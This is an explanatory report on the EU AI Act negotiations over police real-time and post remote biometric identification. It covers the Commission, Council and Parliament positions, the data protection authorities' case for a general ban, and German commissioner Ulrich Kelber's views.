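# The German Federal Data Protection Commissioner and European data protection authorities in the EU AI Act negotiations, 2021–2023

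## The AI Act proposal and the case for police exceptions

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is a European Union regulation that sets common rules for AI systems in the member states. The EU institutions negotiated it from April 2021 to December 2023. One of the hardest questions was whether police may use AI to recognise people in public places. The EU's data protection authorities asked for a general ban on such recognition by anyone. The European Commission and the national governments wanted to ban police from using it except in a few listed cases.

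Germany's Federal Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information (BfDI) supervises how federal authorities, including the federal police, handle personal data, and advises the federal parliament and government. Ulrich Kelber, a former Social Democratic member of parliament, held the office during the negotiations. The BfDI also represents Germany on the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). The EDPS oversees the EU's own institutions and advises on EU legislation.

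None of these bodies has a vote on EU law. The Commission must consult the EDPS when it proposes a law that affects personal data protection, and it may also consult the EDPB on especially important proposals. When it consults both, they write a joint opinion, which the lawmakers may follow, use in part or ignore. Their opinion on the AI Act, Joint Opinion 5/2021 of 18 June 2021, contained the call for a general ban.

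The lawmakers are the European Parliament, which citizens elect directly, and the Council, in which the national governments sit. Each takes a position on the Commission's draft, and all three institutions then negotiate a common text in closed meetings called trilogues. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note from the Council's Spanish Presidency to the member states' ambassadors, gives the dates for the AI Act. The Commission presented its proposal on 21 April 2021, and the Council agreed its position unanimously on 6 December 2022. Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a summary of the vote. The first trilogue began the same day. At the fourth, on 24 October, the negotiators discussed the prohibitions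 and the rules for law enforcement but agreed on neither. The fifth opened on 6 December 2023 and ended in a political agreement.

### The technology and the laws that govern it

Remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their face, gait, voice or another bodily trait with a reference database. With faces, a camera films a place, and software finds each face in the image, converts it into a series of numbers and compares that series with those of the people in the database. The system reports a match when two series are similar enough. It has to scan everyone who passes to find the few people on its list. The Commission proposed no restrictions on verification, in which a system such as an automated passport gate checks one traveller against one document.

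Real-time identification happens without significant delay, while post identification is run later on recorded material. In *AI Act proposal*, a set of slides explaining the draft to a Council working party, the Commission official Kilian Gross (2021) gave a practical reason for treating the two differently: real-time use leaves little opportunity for further checks or corrections. Gross's example of real-time use was police comparing every face on live video of a town square with their database. The example of post identification was the search through selected footage for offenders after the G20 summit in Hamburg.

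Two data protection laws already applied to all this. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds companies and most public bodies, and its Article 9 forbids the use of biometric data to identify people unless one of a limited set of exceptions applies. Police work against crime falls instead under the Law Enforcement Directive, whose more permissive Article 10 allows police to use biometric identification where it is necessary, safeguards exist and EU or national law authorises it.

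The AI Act mostly regulates AI systems as products, imposes duties on their developers and users, and rests mainly on the EU's power to regulate the internal market. But the European Commission based the restrictions on police use of biometric identification on Article 16 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the treaty's data protection article, as its *Explanatory Memorandum* to the proposal sets out. In *Rules on biometrics in the AI proposal*, a presentation to an expert group, the Commission classed the new prohibition as a *lex specialis* to Article 10 of the Law Enforcement Directive, a special rule that takes precedence over the general one. A police force that satisfied Article 10 would therefore still have to satisfy the AI Act.

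This division also explains why the Commission aimed its prohibition at the police and left out private companies, which were already under the stricter GDPR rule. Gross used the example of the Danish football club Brøndby IF, which scans faces outside its stadium to identify banned people. The prohibition would not have applied to the club, but the club would have had to comply with data protection law and with the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management, human oversight and accuracy.

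### Article 5(1)(d) in the Commission's draft

Article 5 of the proposal listed four prohibited practices. Three were banned without exception: harmful subliminal manipulation, harmful exploitation of vulnerable groups, and social scoring by public authorities. The fourth, in Article 5(1)(d), was police use of real-time remote biometric identification for law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces, meaning any physical place open to the public, whether publicly or privately owned. The ban covered only use, so companies could still make and sell the systems. It did not cover identification after the fact ("post" identification) or use for national security.

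Police could nevertheless use the technology where this was "strictly necessary" for one of three objectives:

1. a targeted search for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children;
2. the prevention of a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or of a terrorist attack;
3. the detection, localisation, identification or prosecution of a perpetrator or suspect of a serious offence.

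For the third objective, the Commission defined serious offences using the European arrest warrant, the procedure by which member states hand over suspects to each other. The offence had to fall into one of the 32 categories on the arrest warrant's list, which includes terrorism, murder, corruption and fraud. The maximum sentence allowed by law in the country concerned also had to be at least three years, so an offence could still qualify if courts usually imposed only a few months.

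The proposal also required police to get permission in advance for each use from a court or an independent administrative authority. The court or authority had to be satisfied, on "objective evidence or clear indications", that the use was necessary and proportionate. It had to weigh the harm that might occur without the system against the consequences for the rights of everyone concerned. Each use also had to be limited in time, place and the persons sought. In a justified emergency, police could start without permission and request it during or after the operation.

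A member state that wanted to use the exceptions would have had to pass a national law specifying which of the three objectives, and which offences, its police could invoke. Without such a law, the prohibition would have applied there in full.

### What the Council widened and Parliament deleted

The governments in the Council kept this structure but widened the exceptions. The Council added threats to health and critical infrastructure to the second exception. It extended the third to offences outside the arrest warrant list if they carried a maximum sentence of at least five years. It also allowed police to search for people in order to enforce a criminal penalty, which would include convicts on the run. The Council was stricter than the Commission on one point. Police who started without permission in an emergency had to request it without undue delay and stop at once if the authority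 refused.

The Council also extended the wording to cover use by law enforcement authorities "or on their behalf", which includes use by private firms and others who work for the police. Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas (2023), in *Remote Biometric Identification and Emotion Recognition in the Context of Law Enforcement*, read this as a way to bind such firms to the conditions of Article 5. It does have that effect, but it also means that a firm could run the system for the police whenever an exception applied. The Council excluded national security, defence and military purposes from the whole regulation, as eucrim reported in *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*.

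The Council's description of these changes shifted. In a 2021 compromise draft, quoted by Biometric Update in *Mass biometric surveillance in the EU private sector opportunity or tightening restrictions*, the Council wrote that the objectives for police use and the authorisation process "have been extended". In its final position, the Council of the EU (2022) wrote that the text "clarifies the objectives". "Extended" is the accurate word for the changes on five-year offences and critical infrastructure.

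Parliament, by contrast, deleted all three exceptions, along with the paragraphs on authorisation and national laws, which no longer had anything to regulate. It also removed the limitation to law enforcement, so real-time identification in publicly accessible spaces would have been illegal for companies and all other public bodies too.

Parliament then added a prohibition that the Commission had not proposed, on "post" identification, meaning the identification of people in recorded footage of public places. This prohibition did include an exception for the police, who could search recordings if a judge had agreed beforehand and the search was targeted, strictly necessary and connected to a specific serious crime that had already taken place. Parliament defined "serious" using a treaty list of cross-border crimes, including terrorism, human trafficking, drug and arms trafficking, money laundering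 and organised crime.

The centre-right European People's Party (EPP) group tried to bring back some police use of remote identification, but the plenary rejected its amendments, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*. The Council therefore entered the trilogues with wider exceptions than the Commission had proposed, while Parliament allowed none for real-time use.

### The reasons for the exceptions

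The Commission acknowledged that the technology was intrusive but defended its exceptions as proportionate. Gross told the governments that real-time identification can be especially intrusive "because of the constant feeling of surveillance and the immediate impact", and listed dignity, privacy, non-discrimination and freedom of assembly among the rights that the prohibition was to protect. In recital 19 of the proposal, the Commission reasoned that the public interest in using the system outweighs the risks in a few narrowly defined situations. Its explanatory memorandum applied the same principle to the regulation as a whole, which was to intervene only where there is a justified cause for concern.

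Gross illustrated each exception with a case. In the first, the police use real-time identification to find a kidnapped child quickly. In the second, they have credible indications of a terrorist attack at a particular football match, so they switch the system on at strategic places some hours beforehand to try to stop the attackers before they enter the stadium. In the third, a wanted murderer is reportedly on the train from Madrid to Barcelona, and the police run the system at the station for a limited period. In all three cases the police already know whom or what they are looking for, and they have little time.

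AMBER Alert Europe, a foundation concerned with missing children, also made speed its main argument when it wrote to members of Parliament to ask them to keep the Commission's first exception. More than 250,000 children are reported missing in the EU each year, but that number includes every kind of disappearance, and the argument for speed rests on a much smaller group. AMBER Alert Europe cited research on abducted children who were later found dead, which found that 76% were murdered within the first three hours. If a child is killed that quickly, recordings that officers analyse the next day come too late, and only real-time identification could help. The EPP made the argument in moral terms in Parliament on the eve of the vote. Agence Europe reported in *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’, EPP lobbying* that one speaker said it "says a lot" about groups that they refused AI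 that could be used "to protect children, catch criminals and protect us from terrorism".

At a meeting of justice and interior ministers in June 2021, some governments suggested regulating police use of AI in a separate law instead of the AI Act. Zarkadoulas, who attended the meeting, and Papakonstantinou report that these governments considered police work special and argued that the EU had already recognised this in data protection by writing the Law Enforcement Directive alongside the GDPR. Too few other governments supported the idea, so the interior ministries' concerns had to be addressed through the exceptions in Article 5.

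Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas give the fullest version of the police case. Criminals and terrorists use new technology without any legal restriction, and a ban would leave the police unable to use it against them, or to look for missing minors. They object to Parliament's rule for recorded footage as well. Post identification is in their view a long-standing and successful forensic tool, and a suspect could escape while officers wait for a judge. They also ask why the Commission seemed to trust private companies more than the police, since Article 5 placed no conditions on real-time identification by companies. (The GDPR did, as described above, but their question is about the AI Act.)

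The governments' last argument was that safeguards would keep police use narrow. The Spanish Presidency developed it furthest in November 2023, when it was looking for a deal. Its note to the ambassadors said that law enforcement authorities "must be able to continue to use artificial intelligence in their ...". It warned that the member states had very little room to move on the prohibitions, but it offered Parliament substantial concessions within the exceptions. Searches for victims would be limited to abduction, human trafficking and sexual exploitation. A list of 13 entries, including terrorism, murder, rape and kidnapping, would replace the arrest warrant's 32 categories, and the threshold would rise from three years to four. Police could use the system only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted person, after assessing the effect on fundamental rights and registering the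 system in a non-public database. In an emergency they would have 48 hours to request authorisation, and if the authority refused, they would have to delete all results. Each government would report every year on the use of the systems to the Commission, which would then report to the national data protection authorities.

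## The data protection authorities' case for a general ban

The Commission asked the EDPB and the EDPS for their view on 22 April 2021, the day after it presented its proposal. They replied eight weeks later with *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021), which Kelber had helped to shape. Andrea Jelinek, who chaired the EDPB, and Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, signed it. The two bodies welcomed the proposal and agreed that the EU needed such a law, but they were much harsher about the list of prohibited practices. They wrote that Article 5 "risks paying lip service" to the EU's values because its conditions narrowed the bans so far that they might mean nothing in practice.

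The data protection authorities started from the view that the most intrusive kinds of AI, especially those that affect human dignity, should be prohibited. The Commission had instead classified many of them as high-risk, which would make them legal if they met certain requirements. The authorities' main example was large-scale data comparison that also affects people who have given the police little or no reason to observe them. Live face recognition in a railway station is one such use.

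The EDPB and EDPS therefore asked the lawmakers to forbid, "in any context", the use of AI to recognise human features automatically in places open to the public. The features they listed were faces, gait, fingerprints, DNA, voice, keystrokes and other biometric or behavioural signals. The ban would have applied to companies as well as the police, and to identification both in real time and after the fact. It had no exception for finding missing children or preventing terrorist attacks. The authorities also wanted to prohibit large-scale remote identification online, which the Commission's draft did not cover because it defined public spaces as physical places.

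The authorities' argument concerns remote identification, but this wording, read literally, would also ban airport gates that compare a traveller's face with their passport photo. The traveller knows about the check and takes part in it, and the gate scans nobody else. The authorities probably did not mean to ban such gates, but they wrote no exemption for them.

### Scanning thousands of people to find a few

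The authorities' first argument for the ban was the number of people affected. A remote identification system processes the data of everyone who passes, "for the identification of only a few individuals". The EDPB and EDPS gave the example of passengers in airports and stations. Data protection law protects all of them, and the authorities complained that the Commission seemed to have considered only the suspects.

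From August 2017 to July 2018, the German Federal Police tested three face recognition systems on live video at Berlin Südkreuz station. The systems searched for volunteers, 312 of them in the first half of the trial, whose photos the police had put in a test database. *Ergebnisse des Pilotprojekts zur biometrischen Gesichtserkennung am Bahnhof Berlin Südkreuz* (2018), the federal government's answer to questions from the Left party's parliamentary group, published by the Bundestag, gives the main figures. About 106,000 people used the station each day, and the test cameras captured about 26,000 of them. Even if all 312 volunteers had walked past the cameras on the same day, nobody would have been looking for nearly 99% of the people scanned.

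False alarms are a separate matter. The police checked the results for only some days of the trial. On those days in the second half, the three systems together produced 6,760 false alarms among roughly 2,010,000 people, a rate of 0.34%. At 26,000 people a day, that comes to about 87 false alarms daily. The corresponding figures for the first half were 4,397 false alarms among 930,000 people, which would mean about 123 a day. (The Left's much higher figure of 600 a day comes from applying a rate of 0.67%, from the police's final report, to an assumed 90,000 passengers in the whole station.)

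The rates above count an alarm whenever any one of the three systems reported a match. When all three had to agree, the false alarm rate fell to 0.00018%, or about one false alarm every three weeks at Südkreuz, but the systems then found only about two thirds of the people they should have found.

| At Südkreuz, per day | Any one system raises the alarm | All three must agree | A system without errors |
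|---|---|---|---|
| People scanned | 26,000 | 26,000 | 26,000 |
| False alarms | about 87 | about 0.05 | 0 |

The authorities' argument depends on the top row. Even if better software brings false alarms close to zero, the cameras still scan 26,000 people, so this objection, unlike one based on accuracy, does not weaken as the technology improves.

In response to concerns about errors, the German government said that an officer would assess every alert before the police acted, and that anyone the system had misidentified would face no further consequences. But when the Left asked how well officers had recognised false alarms on their monitors, the government answered that the trial had not tested this. It defended the scanning itself by saying that the systems had only compared faces with a database and had not established everyone's identity. In its view, the trial therefore interfered with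 passengers' rights hardly more than ordinary video surveillance did.

That reply is partly right, because the police do not learn the name of a passenger who matches nobody on the list. But unlike an ordinary camera, the system measures faces, and it can find anyone whose photo the police add to the database the next day. The Commission's conditions on time and place would have reduced the number of people scanned, but even a two-hour search for one murderer at one station would have required scanning everyone on the platform.

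### Notice and anonymity

The EDPB and EDPS called remote identification "frictionless", meaning that people do not have to stop or do anything to be identified. Someone stopped for a fingerprint, by contrast, knows it is happening and can ask why. In the authorities' view, nobody had yet solved the problem of how to inform people properly about remote identification and let them exercise their rights in time, for example to see their data or object to its use.

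The government's Südkreuz answer suggests that the data protection authorities were right to call the question of how to notify people unsolved. The Left asked whether regular face recognition at stations would require an explicit notice or whether a general sign about video surveillance would be enough, and the government replied in the Bundestag paper that it had not yet formed an opinion. Even an explicit sign would not settle much, because commuters would still need to take the train and the sign would also alert wanted people. The Commission's draft dealt with this indirectly by having a court or independent authority examine the use of the technology on behalf of people who would never hear of it.

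The authorities also objected to the loss of anonymity. People reasonably expect strangers in the street not to know who they are. If a camera might recognise them, some will avoid a demonstration, a meeting or a place, so the technology affects freedom of expression, assembly, association and movement as well as privacy. The authorities called this effect irreversible and severe.

The two sides hardly disagreed about this harm, but they disputed whether anything could outweigh it. EY's *Biometric systems in the forthcoming EU Artificial Intelligence* quotes the proposal's statement that real-time police use may "evoke a feeling of constant surveillance" and indirectly dissuade people from exercising their freedoms. The lawmakers kept that statement in the adopted Act, where it appears as *Recital 32* in the European Commission's online edition. Neither side offered much evidence of how large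 the effect is, and the joint opinion cites no study of how people behave around such cameras.

### Whether delay makes identification less harmful

The Commission restricted only real-time identification. Recital 8 of its proposal, which Parltrack reproduces in *Activities of Patrick BREYER related to 2021/0106(COD)*, justified treating real-time and post systems separately by their different characteristics, uses and risks. Post systems were distinguished by a "significant delay", but the draft did not say how long that was, so it was unclear whether an hour would be enough. The legal scholar Ni Loideain (2021) pointed out that the draft defined a post system only as one that is not real-time, and that the recitals added little. Real-time use included "limited short delays", so that police could not avoid the ban by waiting a moment.

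The EDPB and EDPS made the same complaint, but they mainly argued that a clearer definition would not have helped. A mass identification system can identify thousands of people within a few hours. If the police film a political protest and run the recording through such a system the next day, they learn who took part as surely as if they had run it live, and people who expect this may stay at home.

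Gross had defended the distinction by arguing that real-time use leaves little opportunity for checks or corrections. That is a good reason to worry more about live systems if the harm is a wrongful arrest, but it does not address the worry about protest, where the harm comes from correct identification. Gross's own example, the search for offenders after the Hamburg G20 summit, is close to the case the authorities had in mind. Recordings also let the police search for someone who attracted no suspicion at the time, which live video does not.

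The authorities did not discuss the narrow case in which officers search an hour of selected footage for one violent offender, though their ban would have stopped that search too. Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas regard post identification as a proven forensic tool, and in this case they have a point that the joint opinion does not address.

### Whether the purpose matters

The EDPB and EDPS also objected that the Commission's prohibition applied only to law enforcement. They wrote that the intrusiveness of the system "does not necessarily depend on its purpose" and that its use for private security threatens the same rights to private life and data protection.

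The Commission replied that the stricter GDPR already bound companies. This is true, but the authorities, which knew the GDPR well from enforcing it, still wanted an explicit ban. Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas criticised the same gap, asking why the Commission trusted companies more than the police, but they wanted to give the police more freedom rather than restrict everyone further, as the authorities did.

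The argument about purpose is a good reason to extend the restrictions to companies, but it does not show that the police should have no exceptions. A passenger whose face is scanned suffers the same intrusion whether the police are looking for a kidnapped child or a football club is looking for a banned fan. But under the usual legal test, what the intrusion achieves also matters, and that differs greatly between the two cases.

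### Whether authorisation would limit the use

The governments relied most on their safeguards, but the EDPB and EDPS did not believe these would work. They wrote that even with the draft's conditions, the number of potential suspects will "almost always" be high enough to justify continuous use.

The authorities seem to have reasoned from the breadth of the Commission's third exception, which covered suspects of offences ranging from murder to fraud. In a big city, some such suspects are always at large, and any of them might pass through the main station. Even if a judge considered each application separately and found it reasonable, the combined permissions could keep the cameras running all year.

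The authorities gave no figures for this prediction. German criminal investigation departments later ran 313,500 searches in the central police face recognition system in 2025, about 860 a day, up from 121,000 in 2024, according to *Use of facial recognition for suspect identification rises sharply among German police* (2026). These searches identify suspects without live scanning of crowds, and they do not need to meet the conditions that the Commission proposed for real-time use. They do show that the police have many people to look for, and that use can more than double in a year once a system is in place.

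The prediction is plausible for the Commission's draft, because the draft listed many offences and did not require the authorising body to consider what other permissions were already in force. It is weaker for the Spanish Presidency's narrower offer of November 2023, which came two and a half years after the authorities made the prediction.

### Whether mass scanning can ever be proportionate

The underlying disagreement was over whether scanning bystanders should ever be allowed. The authorities opposed it in every case, while the Commission and the governments considered it a serious harm that a sufficiently important aim could justify, case by case.

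The EDPB and EDPS were less definite about proportionality than their call for a general ban suggests. They wrote that remote identification in public places "might present serious proportionality problems". They also wrote that they could not see how "this type of practice" would meet the requirements of necessity and proportionality, but that sentence directly follows the one about identification online, and it is unclear whether it also refers to public places. They named the case law of the EU's Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights as the standard but cited no judgment that rules out every use.

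The authorities also did not discuss the governments' strongest case. If a child has been abducted and the first three hours are decisive, a few hours of scanning at nearby stations seems a minor intrusion. The prediction about continuous use suggests an answer. To find the child in three hours, the police need cameras, software and trained officers already in place, and a city that has paid for them will want to use them for less serious purposes. A total ban would then be justified because the exceptions would not stay small, even if some individual uses would be harmless. This argument is respectable, but it depends on a prediction about how courts and police forces will behave, and a government that trusts its courts can reasonably reject it.

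The authorities had the stronger argument on delayed identification and private use, where the Commission's distinctions did not match differences in harm, but their case against every possible exception was weaker.

### The other demands

The joint opinion asked for four further bans, on practices that the Commission had permitted wholly or in part.

- **Biometric categorisation.** No authority or company should use AI to sort people by their biometric features into groups such as ethnicity, gender, or political or sexual orientation. The authorities added systems whose scientific validity nobody has proved, with the polygraph as their example.
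- **Emotion recognition.** They called the use of AI to infer a person's emotions "highly undesirable" and accepted it only for well-specified purposes, mainly health and research.
- **Individual crime prediction.** Police should not use AI to assess the risk that a particular person will offend or reoffend, or to predict crimes from someone's profile, personality or past behaviour. The reason was dignity: a computer would classify people by their future conduct regardless of their own free will.
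- **Social scoring.** The Commission had banned it only for public authorities and those acting for them, and only over "a certain period of time". The authorities wanted to ban all of it, since social media and cloud companies also hold enough data to score people. The Council of the EU (2021) extended the ban to private actors in a compromise text of the same year.

The EDPB and EDPS wanted stricter control of the systems that remained legal, including a general requirement that an outside body check high-risk systems before they go on the market. The draft did not require this as a rule. The EDPB and EDPS admitted that data protection law does not either, but argued that nobody yet fully understood the risks of AI. They also objected to the exclusion of international police cooperation from the regulation, because European authorities could then rely on high-risk systems that foreign states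 or international organisations operate.

The authorities also wanted every member state to make its data protection authority the national supervisor for AI. They argued that these authorities already applied data protection law to AI systems and had experience in assessing risks to fundamental rights, and that companies would have a single office to deal with. Their legal argument was that the Commission had based the restrictions on police identification on the treaty's data protection article, which requires independent control. The draft mentioned data protection authorities only as one option for market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether AI systems comply with the Act, and it required such bodies to report to the Commission.

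The authorities were asking for powers for themselves, but the legal argument is sound for biometric identification by the police. It is much weaker for AI systems that process no personal data, which the regulation also covers.

The draft created a European Artificial Intelligence Board. The Commission would chair it and could veto its rules of procedure. The authorities wanted a board free of political influence that could act on its own initiative and propose changes to the list of high-risk systems.

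### The EDPS's opinion of October 2023

The EDPS issued Opinion 44/2023, this time without the EDPB, on 23 October 2023. It published the opinion the next day, when the negotiators were discussing the prohibitions at the fourth trilogue. In its announcement, the EDPS (2023) repeated the call to prohibit automated recognition of human features in public spaces and the categorisation of people by biometric features, again citing their intrusiveness and effect on human dignity. Wiewiórowski also renewed the demand for a ban on AI that poses unacceptable risks to people.

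Most of the announcement, though, dealt with the EDPS's future role as supervisor of AI in the EU institutions. As in 2021, the EDPS asked for a clearer description of that role and for more money and staff. It also repeated that data protection authorities should become the national supervisors, and added that they should cooperate with authorities with specific expertise in the use of AI.

Several of the EDPS's requests went beyond the joint opinion. In 2021 the authorities had asked lawmakers in general terms to address the rights and remedies of people affected by AI. The EDPS now asked for a right to complain to a competent authority when a provider or user breaks the rules, and for express power to receive such complaints itself. It welcomed the plan for a European AI Office to centralise enforcement in certain cases, and wanted a vote on the office's management board. It also offered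 to run the office's secretariat, as it already did for the EDPB.

<!-- Note for the editor, not part of the report: I did not use S5, the German text of EDPS Opinion 44/2023. The researcher's note says the tool barred the English PDF as "not to be used" and asks for a check that the bar does not cover the German text, and I cannot make that check. The last subsection therefore rests on the EDPS press release (S2) and does not report what the opinion dropped. If S5 is cleared, that comparison can be added. -->

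## Ulrich Kelber's position and the German government's

Kelber represented Germany on the EDPB and helped write the call for a general ban. The federal ministries, which represented Germany in the Council, wanted to ban live identification but let the police search recordings afterwards.

### Kelber's part in the joint opinion

On 22 June 2021, four days after the EDPB and the EDPS adopted the joint opinion, Kelber issued a press release about it. *Künstliche Intelligenz muss dem Menschen dienen* (2021), a notice from Thuringia's data protection commissioner (TLfDI), contains the full text. Kelber had pressed within the EDPB for a ban on AI that does not respect people's personality and dignity. He said he wanted no AI "in a grey area of fundamental rights" and that he was working for a ban on AI that conflicts with a free and democratic order.

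In the press release, Kelber did not specify which AI he meant or mention cameras, faces or the police. The release linked to the EDPB's announcement, which identified the AI.

On 5 April 2022, Kelber handed the president of the Bundestag the BfDI's activity report for 2021, the *30. Tätigkeitsbericht für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit*. In it, he wrote that he had belonged to the EDPB's team of rapporteurs, the members who prepare an opinion for the whole board, and had "emphatically" supported a general ban on using AI to automatically recognise personal characteristics in places open to the public.

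Kelber helped draft the joint opinion and backed its central demand. It is not known which passages he wrote, so individual claims, such as the prediction that police would end up using the cameras continuously, cannot be attributed to him personally.

Kelber gave some reasons of his own in the activity report. He acknowledged that face and voice recognition can help the police solve crimes, but said that a state can equally use it to monitor and control its citizens. He also pointed out that many existing systems already hold photos, videos or voice recordings, and that it would take little effort to add AI that can analyse them biometrically.

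This second point matters for the police exceptions because, if Kelber was right, a city with ordinary cameras already owns much of what it needs to identify people. Each new use would then require little more, making the exceptions more likely to grow. The German government had defended the Südkreuz trial by comparing it to ordinary video surveillance, but Kelber's point would make that comparison less reassuring.

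Kelber did not reject police AI altogether. In 2021 he opened a public consultation on its use in fighting crime and preventing danger, and put forward several theses for discussion:

- Police should not rely on the general clauses of police law. AI normally needs a specific statute.
- An assessment of its effects on data protection has to come first, and data protection authorities must be able to inspect the system fully.
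- AI must be explainable, and it must not intrude on the core of a person's private life.
- Before parliament grants a new power, it should add up all the surveillance powers that already exist. German lawyers call this an "overall surveillance account".

The last idea applies to legislation the joint opinion's worry about how individual permissions add up.

### The reports for 2022 and 2023

Kelber's entry on the AI Act in the BfDI's *31. Tätigkeitsbericht für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit*, the report for 2022, focused on other practices. He was especially critical of social scoring, which he wanted to ban in every form because of the risk of discrimination. He also repeated his call for a ban on AI that sorts people by biometric features, since it could group them by traits that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects from discrimination. He described Parliament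 and the Council as both still negotiating internally, although the ministers had agreed on their position on 6 December 2022. The entry therefore does not address the exceptions that the Council had just widened.

Kelber returned to identification in public places in the BfDI's *32. Tätigkeitsbericht für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2024), which covers 2023 and reached the Bundestag on 20 March 2024. He called a ban on real-time identification one of the most controversial political questions in the negotiations, along with a ban on police using AI to predict crimes. He recalled that he had supported the general ban in 2021, and he welcomed Parliament's text because it included bans that he and his European colleagues had requested. (It did not go quite as far as they had, since it still let police search recordings with a judge's permission.)

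This entry was also out of date. Kelber wrote that the trilogue was still under way and that he expected a decision in early 2024. He therefore did not assess the exceptions in the political agreement of December 2023.

The section "Biometric identification" in the same report covers Worldcoin, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman that scans people's irises to prove that they are human, and does not discuss police cameras. Kelber objected that people cannot change a fingerprint as they can a password. He accepted biometric authentication only in special circumstances and with a legal basis, for example by the state.

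Kelber's most detailed argument about scanning many people to find a few concerns another proposed law, the EU regulation on child sexual abuse material online. Its supporters called the scanning orders targeted because each would apply to a single service. Kelber replied that the service would still have to search all its users' messages. For WhatsApp, that could affect about 60 million people in Germany alone. He considered this a violation of the essence of fundamental rights that nothing could justify.

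Live face recognition has the same structure as reading private messages. But reading messages is a deeper intrusion than measuring a face, so Kelber's verdict on message reading does not automatically apply to face recognition.

There is little record of Kelber's own views on the police exceptions. In his AI Act entries for 2021 and 2023, he clearly supported a general ban but did not discuss the governments' strongest arguments for exceptions, the cases of an abducted child and an imminent terrorist attack.

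### Generative AI and the open letter

Kelber explained his views on another part of the AI Act much more fully. On 22 May 2023 he submitted written evidence to the Bundestag's digital committee for a hearing on generative AI. In this submission, the BfDI's *Stellungnahme des Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2023), he responded to 18 questions, declining to answer seven because they were outside his remit. The submission did not cover police identification.

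Kelber thought it could make sense for the AI Act to deal separately with foundation models, the large models that other companies build into their own products. Data protection law already distinguishes between the organisation responsible for processing data and a contractor that processes it on that organisation's behalf. A similar division could prevent gaps between the developer of a model and the companies that use it.

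Kelber wanted developers to disclose where their training data came from and how they had filtered it. One reason was that the choice of data shapes a model's "world view", so a buyer who does not know the sources cannot judge whether the model is suitable. He also asked for clear rules on who is responsible, backed by sanctions.

Kelber's main concern was how people could exercise their data protection rights. For example, someone might want a chatbot company to correct false information about them, but the company has bought its model from another developer and cannot change it. Unless the developer has to help, that person might need to pursue every present and future operator of the same model. Kelber therefore wanted developers to set up and document procedures for such requests, and he wanted the company the person deals with to be able to carry them out.

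Kelber also asked developers to label the intended and excluded uses of their models and to show credibly that the models contained no personal data of minors. The second request is hard to meet for a model trained on much of the public web. He suggested filtering the training data but did not explain how a developer could show that the filter had worked.

The committee asked whether the AI Act's risk-based approach, in which duties increase with the danger of a use, was suitable for generative AI. It mentioned as an alternative the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which imposes extra duties on the largest ones. Kelber preferred the risk-based approach because he expected rigid criteria such as company size to become useless quickly. Only months earlier, many people had believed that a few rich technology companies would control all the powerful models, but free and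 open models had already made that doubtful.

Kelber had long supported the risk-based approach. He noted in the report for 2023 that the Act's four levels of risk matched a proposal by Germany's Data Ethics Commission, on which he had served in 2019. But he did not think that weighing risks was enough. Shortly before he left office in 2024, according to heise online's *BfDI Kelber*, he wrote that risk-based approaches could at best supplement the basic principles of data protection, such as collecting data only for a defined purpose and collecting no more than needed. This fits his position on public places, where he wanted a ban rather than requirements for high-risk systems.

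The committee also asked about a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. The letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Kelber agreed with its demands for robust regulation, competent supervisors, transparency, liability for harm and labels on AI-generated content. He doubted that a pause would achieve much without coordinated work on the letter's goals, and he disliked the idea that society must "adapt" to AI.

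He also rejected the letter's concern that AI systems cannot be reliably controlled. He wrote that they "very much" can be with suitable regulation and supervision, but gave no technical reason for his confidence. His reply does not really answer the objection, which was about whether developers can understand and control what their systems do. A supervisor can fine a company or order it to withdraw a product without solving that problem.

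### The coalition agreement and the Council

The Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats formed Germany's government in December 2021. In their coalition agreement, as quoted by the German technology news site Basic Thinking, they rejected the use of biometric recording "for surveillance purposes" and promised to guarantee the right to anonymity in public places and online. The new government's position on this appeared close to Kelber's.

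The government took a narrower position to the Council. In a paper dated 8 November 2022, which the civil rights group Digitalcourage obtained and published, the government ruled out real-time identification but insisted that EU law must not exclude later identification, for example when police evaluate evidence.

Basic Thinking called this a breach of the coalition agreement. The criticism is persuasive for searches through recordings of a crowd, but less so for a short video of one crime, where identifying the attacker is closer to ordinary detective work than to surveillance.

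Four weeks later, Germany joined the Council's unanimous agreement on a text that allowed police to use real-time identification in listed cases. The German minister at the meeting said "there is still room for improvement" and hoped the trilogues would take up Germany's points, according to Biometric Update's *Germany positioned to dig heels in over EU’s AI Act, biometrics use*, a summary of reporting by the news site Euractiv. Germany alone could not have blocked the text, which needed only a qualified majority of governments, but a vote against it would have made the objection harder to overlook.

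In January 2023, Biometric Update reported that Germany was moving closer to Parliament's negotiators and away from the other governments. Germany wanted to ban real-time biometric identification in public but still permit identification from recordings. It also wanted to ban AI that replaces judges in assessing whether someone will offend, the authorities' use of polygraphs and emotion recognition, and systems that monitor employees' performance. It wanted the AI Act to adopt the GDPR's definition of biometric data to keep the two laws consistent.

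The German government's position may not have changed, at least on identification in public places, since it had already opposed real-time use in November 2022. It had failed to persuade the Council, and Parliament was now its best chance of getting the ban.

The government defended the result before the Bundestag's digital committee on 13 December 2023, five days after the political agreement. Klaus Meyer-Cabri, a department head at the justice ministry, said that Germany had always supported a ban on real-time identification and had put a statement saying so in the minutes. The Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 54. Sitzung* (2023) also records him saying that a strict ban had no majority in the Council. He thought that the limits in the compromise, including a judge's approval and a restriction to searches for a specific person, came very close to Germany's preferred ban without exceptions.

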